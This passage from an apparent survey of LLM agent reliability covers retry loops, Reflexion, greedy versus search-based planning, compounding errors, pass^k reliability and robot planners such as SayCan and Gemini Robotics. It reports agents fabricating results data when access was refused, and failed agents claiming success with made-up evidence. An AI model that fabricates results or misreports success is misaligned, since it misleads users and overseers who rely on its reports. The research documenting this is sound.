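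The repeated calls lowered accuracy only slightly on the HotpotQA tasks, where Gemini got 51.9% right making one call at a time and 54.5% right with a plan. They may have lowered it more on GraphQ, a set of questions about a database. Gemini repeated a call in 35.8% of those tasks when it made one call at a time, and got 57.7% right. With a plan, it never repeated a call and got 74.9% right.

### When wrong observations help

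In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found that GPT-4o solved a puzzle more often when some reports of what its actions had done were false. The puzzle was a simulated lockbox, a mechanical device with four moving parts that block one another in ways the agent has to discover. GPT-4o solved it in 23.3% of trials when the reports were accurate. When 40% of the reports were reversed at random, its success rate was 2.85 times as high, or about two thirds.

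The false reports apparently interrupted loops. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever the agent repeated a series of three or more actions within a trial. With accurate reports, loops occurred in about 80% of trials. Loops were least common at the noise level where the agent did best. At higher noise levels, there were more loops and fewer successes.

Their explanation resembles Gumaan's for the deleted steps. When a part doesn't move, the model receives the same description of the puzzle again, so it has little new information that could lead it to choose differently, whereas a false report at least changes the context.

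This result does not justify giving agents bad information. On the physical lockbox, a simple strategy modeled on human trial and error solved the puzzle every time when given accurate reports. OpenAI's o1 solved it in 80% of trials with either accurate reports or camera images that it often misread, though it was faster with ordinary color images. The accurate reports contained enough information to solve the puzzle, but the models used it poorly. Zenkri and Brock note that both models are now out of date, and the simulation had only 30 trials at each noise level.

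### Starting again with a written lesson

An agent that is stuck can also abandon the attempt and start over. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a ReAct agent write down what went wrong in each failed attempt before trying again. In ALFWorld, the program stopped an attempt if the agent had taken the same action and received the same response more than three times, or had used more than 30 actions. The agent then wrote a lesson, the game restarted, and the next attempt began with up to three earlier lessons in the context.

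Over repeated attempts, the agent completed 130 of the 134 games, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than ReAct's when it retried without lessons from earlier attempts. ReAct alone stopped improving after six or seven attempts. It often acted as if it held an object when it didn't, and then took a long series of useless actions. SayCan made the same mistake because it lacked feedback, but ReAct's agent made it even though the game's responses were in its context.

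The figure of 130 games is not comparable with ReAct's usual scores, which come from a single attempt. Resetting a game also undoes every mistake, which is rarely possible in a real kitchen. On HotpotQA, the agent had another advantage, because after each attempt the program reported whether its answer matched the reference answer, which a user with a real question does not have.

Shinn and colleagues tested whether writing lessons helped more than just keeping a record of the last attempt. On HotpotQA questions with the relevant text supplied, they compared an agent that reread its last attempt with one that also wrote a lesson about it. The agent that wrote lessons scored 8 percentage points higher.

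### How much does a failed attempt contaminate the next?

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that a failed attempt left in the context makes later attempts worse, and tries to measure by how much. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$ and every later one with a lower probability $p_1$. The chance of success within $K$ attempts is then

$$1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

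Yang applied this to a coding agent from the company Verdent, which solved 76.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the agent should have solved $1 - 0.239^3$, or 98.6%, within three. To match the actual 81.2%, the chance of success on each retry, $p_1$, has to be only 11.3%. Assuming that each problem takes eight steps, Yang calculates that an agent makes 7.1 times as many errors per step in a contaminated context as in a clean one.

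The close fit is weak evidence, because Yang chose $p_1$ to match the one result it has to explain. The result would fit equally well without contamination if the agent could never solve 18.8% of the problems and had a 93.7% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. It would then solve 0.812 × 0.937, or 76.1%, on the first attempt and 81.2% within three.

Yang's other data show that hard problems alone can greatly limit the benefit of repeated attempts. The agent USEagent solved 33.2% of problems on one attempt and 49.5% within five, although each attempt started fresh. If every attempt at every problem had had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved 86.7% within five. Yang attributes this gap to differences in difficulty between problems. The same differences probably affected Verdent's agent.

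Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't state that the failed attempts stayed in the context, so the agent may not have reread them. Yang concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps. That follows from the model's assumptions, but Gumaan's small agent repeated itself most when the program cleared the context before a retry.

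### Retry, change or stop

Repeating an action is sometimes correct. If a server is briefly overloaded, the agent should send the same request again. If the call is missing an argument, the agent should correct it, and if the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested these three cases with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, five of six models repeated a call after a temporary error at most 37% of the time, and one of those five never did.

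The researchers added a note that described the failure and the right kind of response. The note's position had a large effect on Llama-3.3-70B but little effect on most other models. With no note, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of permanent errors. When the program deleted the failed call and attached the note to the user's original request, the model stopped only 2% of the time, even though the note stated that retrying could not work. When the program kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time.

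Woo and colleagues' program has to work out from the error message what kind of failure has occurred. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, it gave the right advice for only 30% of visible errors, the wrong advice for 4%, and none for the rest. The advice still raised success on these errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. On a second benchmark, it made no measurable difference.

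A retry can also do harm if the first attempt worked. If a payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, a second attempt would charge the customer twice. Robots face the same problem when a detector reports failure after a success. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that retried after unclear errors often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking the state of the outside system before retrying made the agents more reliable.

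An agent that fails to stop may make up data, which can be worse than wasting a few turns. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service that refused access. Without the notes, the agent wrote a results file with made-up data in two of six runs with Qwen3-8B and three of six with Qwen3-32B. With the notes, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no results file.

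## How does choosing one step at a time hold up on long tasks?

ReAct and SayCan both choose only the next step. This works if the step that looks best now also suits the rest of the task, and if the agent makes few mistakes or can repair them. On robot tasks designed so that short-sighted choices cause problems later, planners like SayCan succeeded 13% of the time, while a planner that checked whole sequences of steps succeeded 82%. Yet software agents that act one step at a time now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

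### When the better step now is the wrong one

Suppose a user asks a kitchen robot to put a bag of chips and a soda can on a shelf with room for one object at the front and one behind it. The arm can't reach past an object at the front, and the robot has no skill for taking things off the shelf. The table applies SayCan's rule to the first step, with invented numbers.

| First step | Language score | Affordance score | SayCan's product | Chance of then placing the soda | Chance of placing both |
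|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the chips at the front | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the chips at the back | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The robot puts the chips at the front of the shelf because that is the easier movement, and then it can't put the soda on the shelf. Both affordance scores are accurate, but an affordance score covers only the current skill. A success detector wouldn't detect a problem either, because the skill worked.

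A planner that considers the whole sequence can instead compare the chance that all $H$ steps succeed:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} p(\text{success}_t \mid s_t, \ell_t).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the skill at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the state that the earlier steps would produce. The planner has to predict those states before the robot moves, so it needs a model of how each skill changes the world, which SayCan doesn't have.

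### Searching over whole sequences

*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) includes tabletop tasks designed around this kind of dependence. In one, a robot arm has to get two primary-colored objects onto a rack. A red object is already on the rack, but a blue one is out of reach, so the arm has to pick up a hook, pull the blue object closer, pick it up and place it. Where the arm grips the hook affects whether the pull can work, but a robot that considers only the current skill has no basis for choosing one secure grip over another.

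Text2Motion plans the sequence before the arm moves. It predicts the state after each skill and adjusts the grips, pulling distances and placements together to maximize the product of the skills' success probabilities. It succeeded in 82% of cases, compared with 13% for versions of two earlier methods, SayCan and Inner Monologue. On two long tasks whose instructions hinted at the right order of skills, neither earlier method succeeded more than 20% of the time, although both completed between 50% and 80% of the subgoals.

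The Inner Monologue version, which received a description of the scene after every step, did about as well as the SayCan version, which received none. Such feedback helps when a skill visibly fails, but the damaging step here had probably done what it was meant to do.

These tasks were chosen to expose the problem, so the gap would be smaller on errands like fetching a soda. The planners also knew where every object was, and each task had only ten random layouts.

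In *SayCanPay*, Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023) made a cleaner comparison by keeping SayCan's kind of score and changing only the search. Their greedy planner extends a single plan with the best next action. Their beam search extends three partial plans with several candidate actions each and keeps the best three results at each step, so a plan that scores lower at first can still be chosen. They also tried adding a third score for payoff, which came from a small model trained on expert plans to estimate how close an action brings the agent to its goal.

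The table shows how many of 100 plans reached the goal with Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter language model. For the last column, the researchers replaced Vicuna's suggestions with a list that always contained the right action and two wrong ones.

| Task | Greedy | Beam search | Beam search with payoff score | Greedy, right action always listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 48 | 68 | 70 | 88 |
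| Blocks into bowls | 52 | 52 | 56 | 70 |
| Fetching objects in a grid of rooms | 81 | 94 | 94 | 90 |
| Household chores in VirtualHome | 49 | 52 | 53 | 60 |

Beam search clearly helped on the puzzle and room tasks, where a wrong early move has serious consequences. The other gains could be due to chance. Beam search also roughly doubled planning time, from about 17 to 35 seconds.

The last column shows that a better list of candidates helped more than a better search in three of the four tasks. I think that makes it the more interesting column for anyone hoping that search alone will fix a planner.

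 A search cannot select an action that the language model never proposes.

The results of search also depend on the score it maximizes. On harder versions of the bowl task, with unfamiliar colors and more blocks, another model, Flan-T5, produced 94 correct plans out of 100 using its language score alone. Adding the learned feasibility score cut this to 26, and beam search with the same score produced only 22.

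### Where the trap and recovery rates come from

Afoud and Wu claim that agents that choose one step at a time fall into short-sighted traps more than half the time and recover from an error only about 5% of the time. Both figures come from *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose experiment did not use a ReAct agent.

Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts, one link at a time. The part they searched always contained a route to the answer. The greedy agent took the link with the best immediate score. The researchers defined a trap as a first link that scored near the top but made the answer unreachable or much more distant. They also required every question to offer a better first link.

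| Method | Took a trap at the first step (%) | Reached the answer after a first error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Looking two steps ahead | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE, the researchers' planner | 17.8 | 29.7 |

FLARE simulates several short sequences, has a language model compare their outcomes, and uses the results to revise its estimate of the first step. It then takes that one step and plans again.

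Beam search fell into more traps than greedy choice because it ranked routes by the same immediate scores. Keeping more plans under consideration helps only if a bad start soon lowers a plan's score, as it apparently did in the Hanoi puzzle.

The 5.4% is partly due to the task. Every method failed when forced to start with a trap, and all did equally well when forced to start with a correct link. A coding agent, by contrast, can usually undo an edit to the wrong file.

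Wang and colleagues also prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose action $a$ has a higher immediate score than action $b$, but $b$ leads to a reward of $M$ on the next step and $a$ leads to nothing. The greedy agent chooses $a$ and gets 0, however large $M$ is. Looking one step ahead would find the reward, but a planner with any fixed lookahead misses a reward placed just beyond its range.

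The proof shows that such environments exist, but not that kitchens or code repositories resemble them. It also applies only to agents that score actions without considering what comes later. A ReAct agent can write a thought about later steps before it acts, so its choice isn't necessarily greedy in this sense, even though it commits to one action at a time.

### How errors add up

Even an agent that never falls into a trap has to get many steps right. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$.

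| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets an agent manage tasks about ten times as long. An improvement that looks trivial on a single step can therefore make a large difference on a long task.

Real errors aren't all fatal, though. Let $e$ be the chance of an error at each step and $r$ the chance that the agent repairs it. The effective reliability per step is then

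$$1 - e(1-r).$$

An agent that errs on 5% of steps and can't repair its errors completes 36% of 20-step tasks. If it repairs four in five errors, only 1% of steps fail, and it completes 82%.

Coding agents often recover from their errors. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands. The seven models were mostly from 2025 and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model drafted notes on each run, and two people checked them against the record. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. If every error had been fatal, only about 177 of those runs would have succeeded.

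Steps are also not independent, because one mistake can spoil many later ones. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. Most of the steps in between were reasonable, given the false assumption.

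This pattern was common in the 1,184 failed runs. Their median length was 27 steps, but the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and visible signs of failure typically appeared around step 16. Gumaan also found that after a failed call, small models can become more likely to repeat it, which is a second way for the error rate to rise during a run.

Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with these signals, the agent responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones before the run became unrecoverable. Some of that gap may be because the successful runs involved easier problems, where the right response to an error message is more obvious.

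### Stopping early, failing to stop and looping

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, sort agent failures into ten kinds.

| Where the failure occurs | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Using wrong or invented context; ignoring instructions; lacking necessary information; overlooking information already in the context |
| Control of the run | Stopping before the task is complete; continuing after it is complete; repeating steps without progress |
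| Action | Acting against the stated reasoning; calling a tool incorrectly; an error while the tool runs |

Their dataset can't show how common each kind of failure is, because they created its 303 failures by inserting faults into successful runs and spread them roughly evenly over the ten kinds. Zhao and colleagues counted failures that arose naturally, and recorded what each agent mostly did once its run could no longer succeed.

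| Main behavior after the run was lost | Share of failed runs (%) | Share of all wasted steps (%) | Median further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28 | 15 | 9 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24 | 39 | 21 |
| Stopped quickly | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15 | 29 | 17 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In 82% of the lost runs, the agent carried on. It mainly repeated itself in only 15%. More often, it kept trying new repairs for a problem it had misdiagnosed, which a program that blocks identical calls would miss. The agent made up evidence in 26% of failed runs, usually starting when the run became unrecoverable.

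Stopping quickly is sensible when an agent can no longer succeed, but some agents stop one action before finishing the task. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, describes a run in which GPT-5.4 correctly reported a ride's fare and arrival time but never pressed the final "Request" button.

Weaker models loop far more often. In the same test, an automatic check flagged 60 of 119 failures by a Qwen3.5 model as loops, and one run contained 38 identical swipes in a row. *WorldBench* (2026) found that the smallest models most often failed by reaching the step limit (up to 43% of failures), while stronger models more often finished with a wrong output.

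Some agent programs have no adequate step limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and found 68 possible endless loops in 47 of them. In one, the program kept asking the model for a plan until it received one in a format it could read. A strict step limit like the one ReAct had in 2022 would have ended all of these loops, but it would not have completed the tasks.

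### Planning everything first

ReWOO has the model write the whole plan before any tool runs, then read all the results together, so the model rereads much less text. In the earlier seven-step example, ReAct processes 12,600 tokens. An agent that calls the model once to plan and once to answer processes about 3,700, if both calls need the same opening text.

Planning first can also reduce repetition, as it did for Gemini and GPT-5-mini in tests by Otani and colleagues. But the plan can't depend on anything the agent hasn't discovered yet.

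Lin and colleagues measured this drawback by comparing two parts of their system. One has the language model write several complete plans, then checks each for feasibility. The other adds one skill at a time and checks it against the plan so far. Complete plans did slightly better when the written description of the scene contained enough information, since the planner could choose the most feasible of several. On three tasks where the description did not reveal that an object was out of reach, the system failed to find a usable complete plan 80% of the time. Adding one skill at a time produced a plan in over 90% of cases. It completed the tasks in 40% to 60% of attempts, while complete plans succeeded in 10% of attempts at one task and none at the other two.

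Text2Motion combines the two. It tries complete plans first, and if none works, it adds a single checked skill and tries again from there.

### Search in a text game

Wang and colleagues also added search to a ReAct agent in ALFWorld, using GPT-4o-mini on 200 games.

| Agent | Games completed (%) |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.3 |
| ReAct with beam search | 66.7 |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8 |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting | 77.4 |

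FLARE's gain of 16.5 points is larger than chance would explain. The trained agent came within half a point of FLARE without an explicit search at each step, which suggests that training can teach a model to do some planning ahead in its own reasoning. That may be why the strongest current agents can handle long tasks with a simple loop.

Search uses more computation than choosing one step at a time. On the knowledge-graph questions, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per question, and reaching the same accuracy without limiting the candidate actions took 61,000. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with FLARE beat GPT-4o with greedy choice on two of three question sets and practically tied on the third.

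Search also requires a way to try actions without lasting consequences, which is harder to meet. A game can return to an earlier state, and a program can test an edit on a copy of the code. An agent can't undo sending an email or dropping a glass, so it has to search using predictions of what each action would do, and those predictions may be wrong.

### Checks outside the loop

Afoud and Wu propose that components separate from the agent check its work and be able to reject it. Their design, VReAct, first checks answers with ordinary code that costs nothing to run. This code can reject, for example, an empty answer or an answer to a "who" question that doesn't name a person or organization. If an answer keeps failing, the agent declines to answer and gives the reason.

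In a pilot with an 8-billion-parameter model and five questions that each needed four facts, plain ReAct never produced an answer. Every run hit the 12-step limit or, when the limit was removed, continued until the model's provider cut it off. With the checks, the agent answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. Adding a planner reduced the correct answers to one in ten runs, partly because splitting the question into four subtasks left only three steps for each.

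The eight successes cover only four questions, because the second round of runs repeated the first exactly. Afoud and Wu also point out that their checked agent differed by blocking repeated actions, which alone might have prevented the endless searching. The pilot therefore supports some simple control from outside the model, but doesn't show which part of it mattered.

Checking is harder when the code can't detect a mistake. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the early part of each run and judge whether the run was already lost. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of lost runs when given just the task's name and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable.

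Another option is to run the whole task several times and pick the best result. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave the small model Qwen3.5-9B 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks. A single attempt succeeded 42% of the time, but at least one of the 32 succeeded on 85% of tasks. When the small model chose which attempt to submit, its choice was correct on 54.2% of tasks. The much larger GLM-5.2, choosing from the same attempts, reached 64.6%. Even GLM-5.2 recovered only about half of the possible gain over a single attempt, and this took 32 runs and 32 reviews per task.

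### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suvarna and colleagues report that the best systems had reached 87.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by October 2026. The older models that Zhao and colleagues studied completed 19% to 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks they attempted, though the two task sets may differ.

The scaffold still matters for these agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19% of the tasks with one scaffold and 40% with another. On the 100 command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 ranged from 72.8% to 84.2% across four scaffolds, and Qwen3.5-9B from 25.0% to 43.1%. No scaffold was best for every model. GLM-5.2's best scaffold was the worst for another small model, probably because it required a complicated output format.

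METR, an organization that tests AI agents, describes progress on long tasks with a time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Reaching a long horizon requires considerable ability, but a 50% success rate gives users little assurance that the agent will complete a given task. If errors occurred at a constant rate, an agent with a horizon of $T$ would complete a task of length $t$ with probability $0.5^{t/T}$. An agent with a hypothetical 16-hour horizon would then reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

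The customer-service test τ-bench has a measure for this kind of reliability. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all $k$ do. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

At $p = 0.9$ and $k = 8$, pass@k is almost 100% and pass^k is 43%. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can test eight patches and keep one, while pass^k matters to a company whose agent must handle the same kind of refund correctly for all eight customers.

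To estimate pass^k for a task, an evaluator runs it $n$ times, counts the $c$ successes, and computes the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Suvarna and colleagues report pass@k, but two of their examples include the counts needed to calculate pass^k. GLM-5.2 solved one task in 29 of 32 attempts and another in 26. For eight attempts, pass^k is 41% for the first task and 15% for the second.

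An average score can't replace these counts. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of single attempts in the main experiment. If it had that same success rate on every task, it would complete only about 8% of tasks eight times in a row. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, it would complete 72.8% of tasks eight times in a row, and its user could learn which tasks to give it.

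## Does a robot planner still need a separate affordance score?

The leading robot systems of 2025 and 2026 don't use a separate affordance score like SayCan's. Google's newest robots still use one model to plan and another to move, but the planner looks at camera images and writes its own instructions instead of choosing from a fixed list of skills, each with a probability of success. Knowledge of what the robot can do is now inside the models. This removed the skill list and the hand-set constants, but also the score that could rule out a sensible-sounding step the robot couldn't carry out. Few published experiments isolate the benefits or drawbacks of this change.

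### Scoring each word as the model writes it

One early successor kept the separate score and dropped the list. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, multiply the two probabilities at every token instead of once per skill. For an instruction $i$ and a state $s$, the simplest version picks the next token $w_n$ that maximizes

$$p_{\text{LLM}}(w_n \mid w_{1:n-1}, i)\; p_G(w_{1:n} \mid s).$$

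The second factor, the grounding function, has to score unfinished commands. "Pick up" gets a high score if the robot can pick up anything at all. Once the next token names an object, the score drops sharply unless that object is available. The language model can therefore write any command, and the grounding function steers it away from those that are impossible in the scene.

Several grounding functions can work together because the program multiplies their scores. In a simulated box-packing task, one function came from the network that moved the arm. Another scored any command containing "red" or "knife", the words that stood for hazards, near zero, and a third favored two objects that the user preferred. Success rose from 11% without grounding to 79% with it. Much of that gain probably came from the hazard and preference rules, which the ungrounded planner had no evident way to learn.

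Huang and colleagues also compared their method directly with SayCan's way of scoring every option.

| | Grounded Decoding, greedy | Grounded Decoding, beam search | SayCan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 50 | 60 | 64 |
| Tokens processed, relative to greedy | 1 | 4.3 | 113.7 |

SayCan's method did at least as well as beam search but processed about 26 times as many tokens. So the reasons for dropping the list were computation and vocabulary, and this evidence doesn't show that dropping it improved accuracy.

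The same study compared Grounded Decoding with SayCan on SayCan's real kitchen robot. When the request named the object, both systems planned 85% of tasks correctly and completed 57%. When it didn't, as in "bring me the fruit", Grounded Decoding planned 58% correctly and completed 44%, against SayCan's 33% and 25%. But in this test Grounded Decoding affected only a line of reasoning written before the plan, where an object detector made the model more likely to mention objects in view. SayCan's scoring then chose the skills. The gain came from giving the language model some information about the room, which SayCan's language model never had.

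### Programs as plans

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write a Python program instead of a list of steps. The prompt pairs example commands with code, and the program can call ready-made functions for detecting objects and moving the robot. When told to move right until it sees an apple, the model wrote a two-line loop that repeatedly runs the object detector and keeps the robot moving at a fixed speed until it detects an apple.

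SayCan would need a trained skill for this, because its planner can't combine "until" with a movement. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist, the system has the language model write that function too. Before running anything, it rejects code that imports other software or tries to run text as code.

In this design, the supplied functions and any tests in the generated program have to account for feasibility. Liang and colleagues state that their method assumes every instruction is feasible. In their sample program for moving a coke can, a loop keeps sending the gripper towards the can until the can is in the gripper. If the can were out of reach, nothing in the loop would end it.

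They also ran a comparison with CLIPort, an integrated network that maps an instruction and an image directly to a place to grasp and a place to put down. The version they used had trained on 30,000 demonstrations. The tasks involved colored blocks and bowls in a simulator, with 50 trials per task.

| Tasks | CLIPort (%) | Planner writing ordinary steps (%) | Code as Policies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
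| Long, familiar instructions and details | 78.8 | 86.4 | 97.2 |
| Long, new instructions and details | 0 | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| Spatial, familiar instructions and details | 97.3 | – | 89.3 |
| Spatial, new instructions and details | 0.01 | – | 62.0 |

The integrated network outperformed the separate planner only on spatial tasks it had been trained on, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, and it failed almost completely on new tasks. In 2022 this was a strong argument for keeping the planner separate. It is a weaker argument against current integrated models, which start from far more general training.

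Researchers are still studying generated code. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes Code-BT, which converts a model's program into a behavior tree (a branching structure of conditions and actions) and feeds results back while the robot runs. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) still calls physical grounding the central bottleneck, because code is made of discrete symbols, while a robot's contact with objects is continuous and partly random.

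### Images in, movements out

PaLM-E, which Google introduced in March 2023, is a planner that takes images as well as text as input. An image network converts each picture into vectors like those that represent words inside the language model, and the program inserts them among the words of the prompt. The model then writes the next step as text, and a separate policy carries it out. The model's training included examples of which steps suited which scenes, so its weights encode information about which steps are feasible.

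PaLM-E could also answer a direct question about whether a skill was possible in a given image. In Google's comparison, it did better at this than a value function trained by reinforcement learning, whose values were turned into yes or no answers with a threshold. This is about the closest thing to a test of SayCan's affordance score against its replacement, but it measured judgments about images, not how many tasks a robot finished.

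RT-2, released in July 2023, output movements directly. Google divided each part of a movement, such as the change in the hand's position or rotation, into 256 levels and wrote each level as a token. The same model could answer a question about a picture or produce tokens that moved the arm. Google trained it on web images and text together with robot demonstrations. The web data helped the robot work out which object a person meant, but the robot learned no new physical skills from it.

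Researchers call this kind of system a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It has no fixed list of labels, and its response can depend on visual detail that no label describes, such as which way a handle points. But it outputs a movement for any request, without providing an estimate of whether the movement will work.

| Design | What the planner outputs | Where knowledge of feasibility sits |
|---|---|---|
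| SayCan | A skill from a list | A separate score for each skill |
| Grounded Decoding | Free text | Separate scores for each partial command |
| Code as Policies | A program | The functions supplied, and any checks in the program |
| PaLM-E | Free text, after seeing images | The planner's weights |
| RT-2 | Movements | The weights of the one model that does everything |

### Gemini Robotics 1.5

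In 2025, Google returned to using two models, but not to affordance scores. Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, that calls a vision-language-action model (VLA) as a tool. "ER" stands for embodied reasoning, which is reasoning about physical space and objects. The planner breaks up the task, sends the VLA one instruction at a time in ordinary language, monitors the result and decides when to give the next one. It can also search the web.

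In the report's example, a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London. The planner checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the VLA to put the rain jacket in the luggage. Before acting, the VLA writes its own thoughts, which divide the instruction into steps lasting a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket, and sometimes into single motions, such as moving the gripper left. Both models follow ReAct's pattern, and the VLA's actions are movements of the arm.

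Neither model gives the other a probability of success. The planner has to use the images and its training to judge whether an instruction is reasonable. If it judges wrongly, the error shows up when the robot tries the instruction. In one run, a humanoid robot dropped a water bottle from its right hand. The bottle landed near its left hand, and the VLA's next thought was to pick it up with the left. SayCan would have needed separate skills for each hand and a success detector to register the drop.

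The researchers tested the system on eight long tasks with two kinds of two-armed robot. Some tasks required the robot to look up information, such as how to sort trash. Others required it to remember how a desk had looked and restore it, or to put blocks in a drawer in nine steps. The main score gives partial credit for progress. The VLA alone, with thinking turned on, scored at most 44%. With the planner, the system often scored close to 80%.

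This is evidence for a separate planner, but the VLA is also a smaller model built mainly to produce movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using two models instead of one. A single larger model might have closed some of the gap.

A second comparison is more informative because both systems paired a planner model with the same VLA. One system's planner was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model without the extra training for robots. The report counts the subtask failures by cause.

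| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner (%) | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5 | 9 |
| Ended a subtask too early or too late | 6 | 4 |
| VLA could not complete the subtask | 13 | 9 |
| All | 44.5 | 22 |

Most of the improvement came from planning. Separating planning from movement was not enough, because the general model was also used this way and made almost three times as many planning errors. Google trained physical knowledge into the planner itself, whereas SayCan multiplied the language model's score by a separate affordance score.

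The VLA's failures also fell, from 13% to 9%, although the VLA hadn't changed. It may have received instructions that suited it better, or the difference may be chance. If the instructions are the reason, what the robot can do depends partly on how the planner phrases the request, and an affordance score for a fixed label wouldn't reflect that.

### The models of 2026

Google kept the two-part design in its next generation. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, and a VLA that controls an entire humanoid, from walking to finger movements. The planner observes the room, directs the VLA and tracks progress through tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists better video understanding as one of the main advances, which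 matters because the planner has to detect when a step has ended. The planner can also coordinate several robots, which SayCan's single list of skills could not represent.

Google also uses a new benchmark to test whether the planner can predict that a task is possible, which was one purpose of SayCan's affordance score. The planner now makes this prediction in its own reasoning, without a separately trained function.

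Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced the newest version on 10 November and described it as Google's most capable VLA, with improved dexterity, reliability and safety. Google reported a 96% success rate in a pick-and-pack pilot with Mercedes-Benz, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That is well above SayCan's 60% in an office kitchen, but picking and packing in a factory is a narrow, repeated job, so the figure can't show how well the system would recognize an impossible request in an unfamiliar room.

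### Value functions return as judges

Learned value functions have returned in a different role. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a VLA that improves through practice. A separate value function uses camera images to predict how many time steps remain until the robot finishes the task.

Suppose it predicts 20 more steps, and five steps later it predicts 10. The robot should have had 15 left, so it is five steps ahead of the first prediction. Researchers call this gain the advantage. Physical Intelligence labeled segments of demonstrations and of the robot's own attempts as high-advantage or not, trained the VLA with those labels, and then had it produce movements that fit the high-advantage label. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the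 failure rate.

SayCan used its value function to rank skills while the robot worked. This value function is used to train the robot, which can then act without it. A robot trained this way should attempt fewer movements that fail, but it still has no score it could use to reject one.

While the robot is running, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 can estimate from images what percentage of a task is complete, and the system can use that estimate to decide when to move on. Progress is different from the chance of success, though. A robot that has carried five of six shirts to a suitcase has made a lot of progress, but it has no chance of finishing if the last shirt is on a shelf it can't reach.

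### How good are language models as planners for robots?

If the planner now judges feasibility itself, its judgment has to be good. Two benchmarks from 2025 showed large weaknesses, though the models they tested are now more than a year old.

EmbodiedBench contains 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. In two of them, the model chooses household actions such as finding or picking up an object. In the other two, it navigates or controls an arm through small movements. Models did far better with the household actions. On arm control, the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded only 28.9% of the time. Removing the images hardly affected performance on the household tasks but cut it by 40% to 70% on navigation and arm control.

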